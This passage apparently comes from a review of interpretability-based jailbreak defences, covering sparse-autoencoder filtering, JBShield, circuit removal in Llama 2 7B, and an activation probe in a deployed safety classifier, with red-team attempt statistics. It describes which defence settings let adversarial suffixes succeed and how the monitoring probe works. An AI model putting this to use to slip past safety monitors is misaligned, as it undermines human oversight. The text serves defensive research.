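The results for the second attack, which searches without gradients, are inconclusive. Its median success fell from 19.35 to 9.7 per cent, but in four of the six original models its suffixes worked less often than the plain requests. On 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts, the result depended on which classifier judged success. Average success fell from 23.2 per cent without the SAE to 16.0 with it according to one classifier, and from 44.8 to 41.4 according to another. The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases.

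Saiyed and colleagues give no scores for ordinary ability or false refusals, so the defence's effect on either is unknown. Any harm is likely to be greatest where the protection is strongest. In Gemma 2 9B, suffixes from the original model succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time with an SAE that used about 11 latents per token and 21.2 per cent with one that used 310, but the SAE that used fewer latents also discards more of what the model has computed. The SAE's position also matters, as suffixes succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time with the SAE at layer 5 and 51.4 per cent at layer 35.

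The study doesn't show that interpretable latents are responsible either, because it doesn't compare them with another compression method that loses as much information. Saiyed and colleagues found that suffixes share latents and concluded that attacks converge on a common set, but random texts overlapped with each other almost as much as suffixes did (0.33 against 0.36). Most of the similarity may therefore reflect how the SAE responds to texts of the same kind. Small edits also easily change an SAE's latents, so we should be cautious about inferring a shared mechanism from the overlap.

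### Detecting a jailbreak from the inside

A defence can also leave the computation unchanged until it finds signs of an attack. *JBShield* (2025) looks for these signs using two concepts extracted from the model's activations, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaks. According to Kumar and Ahuja, when it detects an attempt, it adds the same shift to the activations for every input. It relies on the diagnosis more than most defences do, because it assumes that different jailbreaks share a recognisable internal sign. Kumar and Ahuja's results give some reason to doubt this assumption, since they had to choose several changes separately for each jailbreak to restore refusal.

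Mehrbod and colleagues based a defence on a circuit, a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. Using 100 examples, they looked in Llama 2 7B for the connections that make it begin an agreeable answer when a request has an adversarial suffix. Their method removes this circuit, about 5 per cent of all connections, while the model produces the first token of its reply, then restores it for the rest.

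The model refused 80 per cent of the time on 50 test prompts from a general set of harmful requests, and 48 per cent of the time on prompts about hacking and theft. Starting the reply with a random token produced refusals in 30 and 28 per cent of cases respectively, so the circuit added 50 points on the first set and 20 on the second. Mehrbod and colleagues report no test on harmless prompts, although their paper's title refers to detecting jailbreaks. This omission is serious because the model without the circuit almost always began with the same output whatever the prompt. If that output leads to refusals, it may do so for harmless requests too. Mehrbod and colleagues also don't test suffixes optimised against the defended model.

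#### Probes in a deployed safeguard

Companies already use activations to screen real conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system at Anthropic that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It includes a linear probe that reads the activations at every layer as the protected model writes its reply. For each token $t$, the probe multiplies the activations $\psi_t$ by learned weights, and training averages the results over the last 16 tokens:

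$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k} + b\big).$$

The averaging prevents one unusual token from triggering a refusal. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, so the training loss gives each position a weight proportional to $e^{\bar z_t}$. If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.6, 4.7 and 94.7 per cent. A "harmful" label then mostly trains the probe on the third position, and the probe can still treat the opening as harmless.

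The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break their safeguards. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4 per cent of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier made from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The scores of the probe and this classifier were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers, which suggests that the activations provide information the text classifiers miss.

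In the production version, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to the larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of both scores to decide whether to flag a request for refusal. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't affect users, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. It used about an eighth of the computation of an earlier two-stage system without a probe.

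This safeguard has also faced the most demanding evaluation of any defence here. People paid to break it spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. The test covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work alone. It also doesn't establish that adding the probe made the system more robust. Testers had found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the earlier two-stage system. At that rate, we would expect about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, which is hard to distinguish from the one found in this test.

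Explanations of jailbreaks contributed little to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on labelled exchanges, like any other classifier, and did not need to know which features an attack changes. Its success is consistent with the finding that some jailbroken models still represent a request as harmful, since a probe can only use information that remains in the activations. If a jailbreak suppresses a safety feature, the probe can't use that feature, which may be one reason to read many layers. Accuracy did fall when the probe used fewer of them.
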